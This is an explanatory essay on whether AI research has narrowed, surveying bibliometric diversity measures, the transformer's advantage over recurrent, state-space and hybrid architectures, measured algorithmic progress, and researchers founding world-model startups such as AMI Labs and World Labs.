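Papers on language models have multiplied since 2022, and computer science papers have become more alike. It is harder to establish whether AI researchers now use a smaller range of methods, because most studies count topics, and one method can serve many topics.

### Three measures of diversity

Suppose topic $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all papers. The Herfindahl index, which economists also use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, adds up the squared shares:

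$$H=\sum_i p_i^2.$$

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated papers are by summing the squares of each topic's share. It equals 1 when every paper is on the same topic and approaches 0 as papers spread over many. Four topics with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If the shares are 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the index rises to 0.525. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized topics that would produce the same score, about 3.3 in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

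Shannon entropy runs the other way, so a higher figure means more diversity:

$$E=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

The first set of shares has an entropy of 1.85 bits and the second 1.32, while four equal topics would have 2. Small topics count for more in entropy than in the Herfindahl index.

Neither measure takes account of how different the topics are. The Rao-Stirling index does, by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance $d_{ij}$ between them, from 0 for identical topics to 1 for completely different ones:

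$$R=\sum_{i\neq j}d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j.$$

The result is the average distance between two papers picked at random. If all four topics are completely different, the 40-30-20-10 split scores 0.70. If the three largest are minor variations on one kind of language model, 0.1 apart, the score drops to 0.23, although the Herfindahl index and the entropy stay the same.

### Topics up to 2020

Klinger and colleagues first applied these measures to AI in 2020 and revised their study in 2022. They downloaded 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, and picked out about 100,000 on AI. A program then grouped words that tended to appear together in the abstracts into more than 550 topics.

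Diversity rose sharply after 2012 and stalled from 2017, according to the Herfindahl, entropy and Rao-Stirling measures. The early years contain few papers, so the team repeated the analysis with 1,000 papers from each year and got a similar pattern, though some versions showed a decline at the end. Another measure, based only on how different the topics are and not on how many papers each one has, levelled off at different times. The data up to 2020 are therefore evidence that diversity stopped growing, but only weak evidence that it shrank.

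Diversity rose as deep learning took over, even though Koch and Peterson found that output on other methods stayed flat from 2013. This is possible because many of the topics are applications. Using the same kind of neural network to read medical scans, recommend films and track a pandemic adds three topics but no new method. Over the same period, topics typical of symbolic AI lost share. The distances between topics have a similar weakness. They depend on how often two topics appear in the same paper, so two very different architectures will look close if researchers often compare them.

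The study also found that companies do narrower research. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, those with a company author scored lower on every measure. The evidence was weaker when the team compared 188 organisations over three years, allowing for how much each one published. Of 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations, 15 were in the direction of narrower research at companies, but only five were more than twice their margin of statistical error. Nine of the 18 also included a separate adjustment for each organisation, which is hard to separate from the effect of being a company. Of the other nine, only two clearly showed narrower research at companies.

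MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the least diverse organisations for the amount they published, along with Google and Microsoft, although most of these rankings are very uncertain. The four universities also collaborate most with companies. Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as others, even after adjusting for topic, so companies may influence research well beyond their own. The data can't show whether other researchers changed direction as a result.

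*Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an OECD essay on the study, concedes that concentration might simply save researchers from wasting effort on dead ends. A diversity index can't show whether a neglected method is a dead end or a missed opportunity.

### The surge in language-model papers

Klinger and colleagues' data end two years before ChatGPT. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers a later period, 2017 to 2025, using 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. One conference specialises in language, one specialises in computer vision, and three cover machine learning generally.

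Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords through 2022, but the number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The conferences also grew fast, reaching 19,800 papers in 2025. About 19% of that year's papers had the keyword, up from less than 4% in 2022. The other four fifths were on other subjects, at least judging by their keywords.

Diffusion models, most of which generate images, grew almost as abruptly, from practically no papers before 2021 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew nearly ninefold, from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but its share barely changed, from 5.6% to 6.1%. Some of the recent growth probably comes from using reinforcement learning to train language models, so an increase in papers on one approach can partly reflect the success of another.

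Other alternatives remain rare. In 2025, 40 papers had the keyword "world model" and 42 had "state space model", each about 0.2% of the total, though both counts had roughly quadrupled in a year. A state space model carries a running summary of the input forward instead of comparing every part of the input with every other part, as a transformer does.

Small topics can grow quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban devised a test to identify topics about to do so, based on how new they are, how fast they are already growing and how many conferences they have reached. They set its thresholds with data up to 2021 and applied it to topics in 2022. Of the 71 topics that passed, 19 (27%) had at least tripled by 2025, compared with 13.5% of all the topics they followed. World models and state-space models both passed in 2025, so they are more likely to triple than most topics, but if the past is a guide, they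 probably will not. Even if they did, each would have only about 120 papers a year.

These figures depend heavily on which keywords are counted. The program checked only titles and authors' keywords, so it missed papers that used a language model without mentioning it there. Counting only the exact label "large language models" gives 1,296 papers in 2025, or 6.5% instead of 19%.

Measured diversity also depends on the number of categories. *Paper Espresso* (2026) sorted 13,388 papers into detailed topics and found that monthly entropy stayed at about 7.9 bits, equivalent to an even spread over some 240 topics. It interprets this as a sign that research is continuing to diversify, although steady entropy shows only that diversity isn't falling. When the same project merged its detailed topics into broader ones, the five largest covered more than 56% of the papers.

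### Are papers becoming more alike?

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to choose topics by directly comparing the words in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year and discipline, it takes random pairs of papers and measures the distance between their technical terms, from 0 if both use the same terms equally often to 1 if they share none.

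The similarity between papers in mathematics and physics hardly changed. Papers in health and the life sciences seemed to be growing more alike, but most of the effect disappeared once Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard passages such as licence and author-contribution statements. Computer science papers converged almost steadily from 2015, and slightly more slowly after 2022. That trend began seven years before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have started it. The team attributes it to researchers concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI.

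That is probably part of the explanation, but the biomedical result is a reason for caution. Computer science papers also became more standardised over the decade. The share with a common five-section layout rose from 25% to 55%, and the average paper got longer, which makes overlap more likely. The team removed standard phrases from biomedical papers but not from computer science ones. The change in the average is also small, about 0.016 over ten years on the scale from 0 to 1. However, two random papers have so little in common that even a real narrowing would move the average only slightly.

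Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, measured how concentrated the vocabulary of computer science is, using the abstracts of 7.2 million papers. They took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure economists use for income inequality, which is 0 when all words are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, then rose to 0.33 by 2025.

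The timing matches the stall that Klinger and colleagues found in a much larger collection. But AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same years. The words may therefore have become more concentrated because more people were working on AI, even if AI itself stayed as varied. Lu and colleagues also report that 54% of researchers' moves between AI, computer systems and theory ended in AI. This is less dramatic than it sounds, since the figure would be 50% if every move were into or out of AI and the two flows were equal. Still, AI gained more people than it lost every year.

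The paper argues that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas from which the next one could come, but its evidence is mixed. AI produced more new terms after each breakthrough, while the rest of computer science produced fewer than before 2012. The field may have plenty of material if the next important idea comes from inside AI, but the decline elsewhere matters more if it comes from outside, as ideas from neuroscience once did.

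### Steady numbers, falling shares

Software engineering, the study of how to build and test programs, is an example of what happens to other methods when a field adopts language models. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) classified all 4,790 research papers from the field's three main conferences since 2018. AI was central to 13.1% of the papers from 2018 and 54.7% of those from 2025.

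The conferences published about 325 papers without AI a year between 2018 and 2022 and 340 a year between 2023 and 2025. Because total output grew by half, the share of papers without AI fell from 72% to 51%. Their number held steady overall but fell in 12 of 21 problem areas.

The range of AI methods in the field narrowed more clearly. Language models featured in 79% of the AI papers in 2025, while work on other kinds of deep learning grew until 2022 and then declined. Only 4.3% of the AI papers since 2018 questioned the prevailing methods or developed alternatives to them. A language model did most of this sorting from titles and abstracts, and its labels matched those of human readers on this question about 85% of the time. Software engineers mostly use AI rather than invent it, so their choices show which methods are in demand more than which ones AI researchers are exploring.

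### Counting architectures

A few studies count architectures directly. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used a language model to identify the architecture in the abstracts of language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022. Recurrent networks peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while transformers rose from nothing to 47%.

The change was remarkably fast, but the leading architecture had nearly the same share at both dates. On these figures, language researchers replaced one favourite with another, and their work was only slightly more concentrated afterwards. Concentration may well have increased since 2022. The word "transformer" appeared in only about a quarter of the papers that had moved away from recurrent networks, so a keyword search can miss many such papers.

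Public code can help check what researchers actually build. *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (2025) traced reused components through 55,997 public code repositories. From 2019, the most common combination every year was a transformer component in language software, and its share peaked at nearly 30% in 2023. Transformers then spread into image generation and into systems that combine text with pictures. Counting topics would make that spread look like growing variety, even though the architecture was the same.

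### What the papers leave out

Most of these studies sample venues where new methods are fashionable. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) finds that journals publish relatively more on expert systems and fuzzy logic (reasoning with statements that can be partly true), while conferences favour robotics and deep learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compared papers from two top machine learning conferences with about 580,000 other machine learning papers. As the two conferences moved towards deep learning, the other papers drifted further away from them. Conference data therefore probably exaggerate how narrow the whole field has become, although they may describe its most influential part well.

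Researchers also change where they publish. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established language researchers and found that they published about 4% of their papers at general machine learning conferences in 2015 and 31% in 2025. Most of the shift came from researchers choosing different conferences rather than changing topics. Three of the five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's study are general machine learning conferences, so some of the increase in that study may be work that language researchers would once have published elsewhere.

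Counting papers also gives every project the same weight, whatever it costs. If money is concentrated on fewer methods than papers are, as the funding figures suggest, publication data understate the differences in how far researchers can develop each method.

Companies don't publish everything they try. Klinger and colleagues expected the unpublished work to be mostly applied, and so to reveal little about new methods. But a company that tested ten alternatives to the transformer and published none of the results would look the same in these data as one that had tested nothing. Other researchers might then repeat all ten failures or abandon an idea that had nearly worked.

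## Whether the transformer won on merit

Transformers overtook recurrent networks in language research within a few years of their introduction in 2017, and researchers had good technical reasons for switching. A transformer learns to predict text with far less training compute (the arithmetic operations used to train a model) than a recurrent network, and this advantage seems to grow as models get bigger. But some of the advantage depends on the chips transformers run on and on years of tuning that competing designs never received. In at least one large controlled test, a design that replaced most of the transformer's attention with a less compute-intensive mechanism performed better than the transformer.

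### How attention works

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Attention then updates each list with information from earlier tokens. In "The mechanic replaced the battery because it was dead", for example, the list for "it" needs to pick up information about the battery.

The network multiplies every token's list by three grids of learned weights, which gives three new lists. The query represents the kind of information that would help to interpret the token, the key represents the kind that the token can supply, and the value holds the information itself. To score how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, the network multiplies the query of $i$ by the key of $j$, number by number, and adds up the results. It divides the total by the square root of $d$, the length of the lists, so that longer lists don't produce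 extreme scores. Finally it turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}.$$

If "it" scores 3 with "battery", 1 with "mechanic" and 0 with "replaced", and every other score is far below zero, the shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The network mixes the values in those proportions, so "it" receives mostly information about the battery. Each layer does this many times with different weights, and a large model has dozens of layers.

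Attention computes a score for each token paired with itself and with every earlier token. A text of $n$ tokens therefore requires $n(n+1)/2$ scores, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 2 million for 2,000. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of attention but only doubles the rest of the network's work, so the work of attention matters most for long documents and large collections of code. The model also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text.

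A recurrent network avoids both problems because its running summary has a fixed size. However, it can't process token 1,000 until it has finished token 999. During training the whole text is already available, so each layer of a transformer can process every token at once, using the large matrix multiplications that graphics chips do well. This advantage is much smaller when the trained model generates text, because it has to produce each token before starting on the next.

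### Fixed memories and whole blocks

State-space models keep the recurrent network's fixed-size memory but can still train in parallel. In the simplest case the memory is a single number $h$, which each token $x$ updates by multiplying and adding:

$$h_1=a_1h_0+b_1x_1,\qquad h_2=a_2h_1+b_2x_2=(a_2a_1)h_0+(a_2b_1x_1+b_2x_2).$$

In a linear recurrent network, each step multiplies the old memory by some amount and adds something new. Two steps combined have the same form, so a computer can merge steps in pairs, then merge the results, and process a thousand steps in about ten rounds. Older recurrent networks pass the memory through a nonlinear function at every step, so their steps can't be merged this way. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, uses the current token to calculate how much old memory to keep and how much new input to add, so it can learn to retain a name and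 let a filler word fade.

The weakness of state-space models is that their fixed-size memory has to discard information. Given a phone book followed by a question about one name, a transformer can look up the entry because it has kept a key for every token, but a state-space model can answer only if it kept the right number before the question arrived.

Diffusion language models can generate several words at once instead of one at a time. In a common version, developers hide a random portion of the words in each training text and train the network to fill them in. To write, the model starts with a block in which every word is hidden, predicts them all, keeps the most probable predictions and repeats the process for the rest. It might finish 200 words in 20 passes instead of 200. But words chosen in the same pass can clash, so if "New York" and "Los Angeles" both fit a gap of two words, the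 model may produce "New Angeles". The network that makes the predictions is often a transformer, so a switch to diffusion would not necessarily displace the architecture.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known explanation of why some AI methods win is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that programs built on researchers' own understanding of a problem do better for a while, but repeatedly lose to general methods that can use more computing power as it gets cheaper. His examples include chess, where programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat those built around human strategy, and speech recognition, where statistical models beat hand-written rules.

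The speech contests that DARPA ran in the 1980s fit Sutton's bitter lesson well, as does AlexNet. The lesson explains much of why learned systems overtook symbolic AI, but it helps much less in choosing between two systems that both learn from data. Transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models are all general methods in Sutton's sense, and people designed all three by hand.

Whether a method uses computation well also depends on the computer. On a machine that did one calculation at a time, a recurrent network would lose nothing by taking tokens in order, and computing attention's extra scores would only add work. The transformer appeared when researchers already had chips that did thousands of calculations at once, which is an example of Hooker's hardware lottery. A supporter of Sutton could fairly reply that these are the chips we have, and that a method suited to them is more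 useful. That is a good reason for a company to build transformers today, but a weaker reason to think transformers would have won if chipmakers had spent the past decade on different hardware.

### How far ahead of recurrent networks

In the most informative direct comparison, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017, on the same kind of web text. The transformers had from 1.6 million to 29 million weights and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

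The gap grows because the two architectures improve at different rates. If the avoidable part of the prediction error falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for an LSTM trained with compute $C$, and as $bC^{-\beta}$ for a transformer, then the transformer matches the LSTM with a fraction of the compute, and the saving is

$$\text{saving}=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

If the exponents are 0.08 and 0.10, for example, the saving grows as $C^{0.2}$, so a thousand times as much compute makes it about four times larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from their own measured exponents that the saving is about 77 times at the scale of 2017 models. They estimate 352 times at the scale of 2023 models, even for an early transformer without later refinements.

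The figure of 352 comes from extending a trend measured on tiny models, and a small error in the exponents would change it a great deal. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years finding good settings for large transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap, as later happened with SGD, a training algorithm that experts had thought unsuitable for transformers. They also left out newer recurrent designs. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that researchers in 2017 were right to switch, but it can't show how good a recurrent network would be after ten years of the same research effort.

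### Closer rivals

Improvements to the transformer have been hard to reproduce. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt many published modifications in a single code base, starting from a model with about 220 million weights. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that did help were mostly small changes or had been developed in the same code base. The original design may already have been very good, or new ideas may look better in the software where their inventors tuned them. The second explanation would also count against outsiders' architectures.

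The ranking of architectures can also change with model size. Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures in 2022 and found that the best one at a given scale was not always the best at another. The plain transformer improved most reliably as it grew, though it didn't lead at every size. A laboratory that tested only small models could therefore have picked an architecture that does worse at large scale.

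Image recognition is a better test of whether a rival was dropped too soon, because convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image, had a long record of success before transformers arrived. By 2022 transformers held the top five places on ImageNet, according to Fishman and Hancox-Li, who suspected that the path research had taken might partly explain the lead. A year later Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, for up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips. The best scored 90.4% on ImageNet, about as well as transformers trained with similar resources. In this case, much of the transformers' apparent superiority came from being trained with more resources.

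No one has shown the same for language, but mixing architectures has worked well. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models with eight billion weights on the same text, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but fell behind when they had to copy from the text or learn from examples in it, as the phone book problem would suggest. A hybrid in which 7% of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all twelve standard tasks, by 2.65 percentage points on average. The researchers predicted that the hybrid could generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer.

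Companies soon put hybrids into products. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, include versions with nine Mamba layers for each attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released a month earlier, has three linear attention layers for each full attention layer. Linear attention omits the softmax step, which turns attention scores into proportions, so the model can add keys and values into a fixed-size table instead of storing them all.

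In January 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax released a model that used mostly linear attention, which needs less computation than full attention. It returned to full attention for its M2 model that October. Its engineers explained that the mostly linear design had looked just as good on standard benchmarks but showed weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. They also found the software for linear attention less mature. The reversal is therefore probably evidence of both the transformer's merit and its head start.

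### What has made language models better

If the transformer accounted for nearly all the progress in language models, that would strengthen the case both for it and for looking for something equally good. Estimates of its share vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed 103 transformers and 127 other models. They calculated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7, while better methods overall, including the transformer, reduced it by a factor of more than 20,000 over about a decade. Because these factors multiply, the transformer's share is $\log 7/\log 20{,}000$, or about 20%.

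Gundlach and colleagues can account for a saving of only about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023. This combines a factor of 352 from the early transformer, 3.7 from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and 2.6 from everything else they counted. On a log scale, the transformer's share is 72%. They also credit Ho and colleagues with a saving of 60 times for the transformer instead of 7, which would roughly double the 20% share. Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether the saving stays constant or grows with compute. Either way, the transformer was worth far more than most of the small refinements that followed it.

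Since 2019, better data seem to have mattered more than better models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public recipe and each year's public text. From 2019 to 2025, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so a rival architecture might well benefit from the better text too, although every recipe they tested was a transformer.

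Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it was meant to keep training from breaking down as models grew, and a test on small models barely measures that. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) likewise disputes the idea that architecture research is mostly a search for small tweaks that lower prediction error.

Promising alternatives are hard to spot when their benefits depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a mixture of experts, a network that activates only some of its parts for each token. It might save 10% of the cost at one scale and three quarters of it at a scale 100,000 times larger. Some methods could even harm small models but help large ones. University researchers would probably abandon such a method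 after testing it on a small model.

### Exploration inside the leading laboratories

The companies that can run large tests are still finding better methods. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to a similar disclosure by OpenAI by publishing the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress.

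"Algorithmic progress" can mean a new architecture, cleaner training text or a better way of rewarding correct answers, so the compute figure alone doesn't show how widely Anthropic is exploring. Some of the gains clearly came after pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities. Reinforcement learning can produce such gains without a change of architecture.

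OpenAI's record is similar until 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A new architecture could cause this acceleration, but so could more compute or better text. OpenAI also has only a small sample of unseen data on which to measure it.

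*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes a field whose methods look varied but mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data. Laboratories have a strong incentive to look for a better predictor than the transformer, since saving even a few per cent is worth a lot to a company that spends billions on compute. They have less incentive to look for an approach that doesn't start with prediction.

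Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told students he would bet on another architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", according to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%, according to the publication *Transformer*. These remarks don't show how many people or chips either company assigns to looking for such advances.

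### The Frankle-Rush bet

In 2022 the researcher Jonathan Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the record on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, bet against him.

With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks very likely to win. No publicly known model without attention leads most language benchmarks. In October 2025, 19 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) put the chance of a Frankle win at 98%. Traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* put it at only 64% in April 2026, but they were betting play money, so a mistaken price could easily persist.

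Rush's best remaining hope of winning the bet is probably its wording. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the full designs of their best models. If one turned out to be a hybrid with a few attention layers, Rush and Frankle would have to decide whether it was "Transformer-like". Most people would probably say it was, so the bet is easier for Frankle to win than its title suggests.

A win for Frankle would also provide little evidence about the designs that nobody tried at full scale. One Manifold trader stopped betting against the transformer after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. The trader expected the transformer to keep its lead for lack of challengers, whether or not a better design was possible.

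## Researchers and startups backing other approaches

Several researchers who helped create today's leading AI methods now run companies pursuing other approaches. In the first half of 2026, three startups founded by such researchers raised about $1 billion each. These founders know from experience how large laboratories choose what to study, but they also need investors to believe that language models will fall short.

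### What researchers say about money and careers

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist. Axios reported that he had clashed with its leaders over the direction of research. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that a "herd effect" made everyone in Silicon Valley work on the same thing, leaving little room for approaches that might do better in the long run. In 2024 he had advised students not to work on language models, because large companies controlled the subject and a student could add little.

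Louis Castricato reached a similar conclusion as a student. In his eighth year of research on language models, he quit his doctorate at Brown University and founded Overworld, which builds video game worlds that respond to the player. In the Associated Press article *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), he says of language model research, "Now it's just applications." That seems to conflict with the rapid algorithmic progress that Anthropic's chief science officer describes, but most of that progress now happens inside companies, where a doctoral student can't take part.

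Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, told a TED AI audience in October 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers. He said that record amounts of money and talent had narrowed the research, because investors press for returns and academics worry that a rival will publish first. He recalled that the transformer came out of lunch conversations and whiteboard sketches at Google, and that no manager was asking for a better score.

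Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies like scaling (making models bigger and training them on more data) because it is a low-risk way to spend money, whereas nobody can promise that research will lead anywhere. Sutskever has a startup to promote, but the Apple scientist whom Koch and Peterson interviewed, who does not, said much the same. Sutskever also noted that AlexNet ran on two graphics cards and that the original transformer experiments used no more than 64, so new ideas may be cheap to find, even if proving them at full size is expensive.

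François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, told Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had probably set back general intelligence by five to ten years. He thought its success had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their best work and had drawn nearly everyone into language models. Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery" and later led research at the AI company Cohere, also criticises secrecy in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, and adds that universities can no longer take a meaningful part. A result six months after Chollet's interview counts partly against his view. OpenAI's o3, a language model with extra reinforcement learning, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles he had designed to defeat memorisation, though that run used an enormous amount of computing.

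All six have founded companies, and investors are more likely to fund most of them if language models look like a dead end. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Hooker's Adaption Labs raised $50 million, while Jones co-founded Sakana AI and Chollet co-founded Ndea. The six are good sources on the pressure inside laboratories because they felt it themselves, but they are much less reliable on whether their alternatives will work. Researchers who happily stayed with language models have also had less reason to give interviews about that choice.

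### Whether language models will be enough

Critics of scaling often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, 76% of respondents said "scaling up" current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognition.

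AAAI (2025) reports that the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% mainly worked or studied at universities and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. University researchers also can't afford to train the largest models, which gives them a reason to hope that other approaches will matter.

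The question's wording is a bigger problem, because "unlikely" could be the answer both of researchers who think language models need just one more big idea and of those who think the field has to start again. The respondents were also judging the models of early 2025 or before, and language models have since become much better at reasoning and coding.

Of the people who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. That is about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample, which is a lot of support for an approach that has attracted very little private money.

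Many researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect much more progress from language models, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that general intelligence "could come as early as 2026", and notes that such forecasts help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware, so both camps have money at stake. Demis Hassabis is somewhere in between. He gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are missing, but also thinks that existing techniques might reach general intelligence "with some innovation".

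Part of the disagreement is over whether a program can learn how the world works just by predicting the next word. Transformer describes two experiments that suggest different answers. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it the board or the rules. They found that the model had formed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. In a later study, transformers learned to give almost perfect driving directions for New York City, but their internal maps contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, accuracy fell to 67%. Both experiments used small models trained on only one kind of data, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

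Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research raised the possibility that language models could become good enough at research to invent their own replacement. He doubts that this will happen soon, but other researchers expect it within a year or two. If they are right, money spent on language models also indirectly funds the search for alternatives.

### AMI Labs and world models

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds world models with the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what will happen instead of every pixel or word.

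Suppose a camera films a car passing a row of trees. The car covers 100 pixels and moves predictably, while the leaves cover 10,000 pixels that flicker at random between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). A model that predicts pixels can do no better than guessing 0.5 for each leaf pixel, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel and 2,500 in total. Getting the car completely wrong would add at most 100, so nearly all the error comes from details that nobody could predict.

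A JEPA has an encoder $f$, which turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor $g$, which forecasts the next list. If $x$ is the current image, $a$ the action and $y$ the image that follows, training reduces

$$\lVert g(f(x),a)-f(y)\rVert^2.$$

The encoder can keep this error low by recording the car's position and leaving out the leaves. But an encoder that gives every image the same list has zero error and is useless, a failure researchers call collapse. One remedy is to compute $f(y)$ with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Another, which LeCun and Randall Balestriero published in 2025, is to require the lists for different images to spread out evenly in every direction. The encoder might also leave out unpredictable details that matter to a driver, such as when a traffic light will change.

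The most informative published test of LeCun's approach is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while he was still there. His colleagues trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The robot's software is given a photograph of the goal and uses the model to predict where different sequences of movements would lead. The robot makes the first move of the sequence predicted to end closest to the goal, then plans again. In unfamiliar laboratories it picked up and placed objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, compared with 10% to 15% for an earlier model that imitated demonstrations. But the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps. V-JEPA 2 also learns far less efficiently than a child, since a million hours is about 170 years of waking life.

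Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports that an October 2026 study by LeCun and Balestriero found that a small model with well-chosen data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. This supports LeCun's view that size is not all that matters, though a better internal picture is valuable only if the system can then do more. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that studies from LeCun's circle in May had found that current JEPA models remain brittle.

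AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, so investors including Nvidia and Samsung got about 23% of the company. In September an AMI vice-president said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). A reasonable test of success would be whether a robot can complete unfamiliar tasks with many steps, without pictures of each step, after less training than its rivals need.

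The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, also raised $1 billion in 2026, at a reported valuation of $5 billion. Li divides world models into renderers, which produce convincing images; simulators, which are physically accurate enough to train robots; and planners, which work out what an agent should do. AMI is trying to build planners, while World Labs has so far shown mostly scenes that people can explore, for games, film effects and robotics. The company admits that its Real-Time Frame Model, which generates interactive video, shows "what a viewer would see, not what is". In November it released a system called Atlas to developers, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*.

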